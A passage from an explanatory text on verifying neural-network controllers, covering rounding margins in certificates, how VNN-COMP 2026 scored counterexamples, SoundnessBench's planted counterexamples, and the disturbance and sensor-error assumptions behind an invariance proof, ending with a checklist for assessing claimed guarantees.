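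A valid certificate can still rest on wrong constraints. The triangle for h₁ is valid only if the unit's input lies between -0.6 and 2.6, so those bounds need their own certificates. The constraints should also use the weights as the processor stores them, because a proof for a weight of 0.8 does not strictly cover a stored weight of 0.800000012. The constraints can represent stored weights exactly because every floating-point number is an exact fraction. The certificate applies to real arithmetic, so the proof also needs a margin for the controller's rounding errors.

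### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks counterexamples

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but rounding complicates the check. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small amount. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changes the problem, because a property can be true as written but false once the constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

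In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the input constraints exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalised.

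Suppose the property is that Controller A's output stays below 1.00005. The property holds, but a tool that offers x = -2 as a counterexample still gets full points because the output there is within 0.0001 of the limit. This tolerance keeps tools from losing points over harmless rounding differences, but it sometimes rewards a wrong answer. Anyone using the results as evidence about a particular property should rerun the counterexample on the deployed controller.

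False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because they supply no input to run through the network. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with networks trained to violate the specification at chosen inputs and satisfy it almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss the violations. The original set has 206 of these planted counterexamples in 26 networks, some with tanh or sigmoid units, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

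*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance had a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 instances. Five tools each proved 14 of them, and not all of those proofs were penalised. α,β-CROWN settled 59 instances correctly and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Vibecheck and PyRAT received none, but PyRAT settled only 21 instances. A record without penalties is useful evidence about a tool, but it cannot show that a particular proof is right.

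### Assumptions about the plant and sensors

Rounding is usually the smallest difference between a proof and a working system. The plant model is only approximate, and unmodelled forces such as wind or friction act on the real plant. Engineers often represent all of this by a disturbance w added to the next state:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w.

Without a disturbance, Controller A moves every state in [-2, 2] to within ±1.4. If |w| ≤ 0.6, the next state therefore stays within ±2, and [-2, 2] is still invariant. No larger bound on |w| keeps the interval invariant. For example, a constant disturbance of 0.7 moves the state from 2 to 2.1, then to 2.22 and 2.364, and it keeps growing.

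The smaller interval [-1.5, 1.5] is invariant even with |w| ≤ 0.7, since the state 1.5 moves to at most 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If the bound on |w| exceeds 0.75, no bounded interval is invariant. Convergence is lost at much smaller disturbances, because any constant disturbance, however small, keeps the plant from settling at zero. A constant disturbance of 0.6 can hold it at 2 forever.

Sensor error affects the two properties differently. Near the ends of the interval, Controller A's output is at its limit, so a wrong reading may not change it. Without other disturbances, [-2, 2] stays invariant for sensor errors up to 1.5. With an error of 1.5, the plant can be at 2 while the sensor reads 0.5, which gives u = -0.4 and leaves the state at 2. But a constant sensor error of only 0.1 makes the state settle about 0.133 from zero. The network also receives readings from outside [-2, 2], so the query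 set for its output must include them.

Logs from the running system can show when an assumption has failed:

| Assumption | What can happen with Controller A | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model and disturbance bound | With a disturbance of 0.7, the state leaves [-2, 2] | The next state differs from the model's prediction by more than the bound |
| Sampling time | If the input changes only every third step, a small state is multiplied by -1.184 each time and grows | Gaps between updates exceed the assumed interval |
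| Delay | If the first input arrives one step late, the plant moves from 2 to 2.4 | The time from measurement to actuation exceeds the assumed limit |
| Sensor error | A constant error of 0.1 moves the resting point to 0.133 from zero | Two sensors for the same quantity disagree by more than twice the error bound |
| States inside the query set | Beyond 5, the state grows without limit | A reading lies outside the set by more than the sensor error |

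The first sign needs an allowance for sensor error, which affects both the prediction and the measured result. For this plant, a sensor error of up to E can add up to 2.2E to the difference between them. With a disturbance bound of 0.6 and a sensor error of up to 0.05, only a difference above 0.71 proves that an assumption has failed. A log without such differences doesn't prove the bound, for the same reason that simulation couldn't prove the controller safe.

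### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. Which network file does the proof cover? It should be identical to the deployed one, including any input scaling, clipping or monitor.
2. Which arithmetic does the controller use? Ask for the number format, the order of operations and a proved rounding bound that is smaller than the proof's margin.
3. What is the query set? It should contain every allowed starting state and, for claims about the network's output, every possible sensor reading.
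4. What does the proof assume about the plant? Ask for the model, the disturbance bound, the sampling time, the longest delay and the sensor error, with the evidence for each.
5. What exactly is the claim? An output bound, an invariant set, safety for a fixed number of steps and convergence are different results. Ask about any excluded area around the target.
6. Is there a certificate, and has someone checked it with a separate program in exact arithmetic? If there is none, ask which verifier produced the result and whether it accounts for its own rounding.
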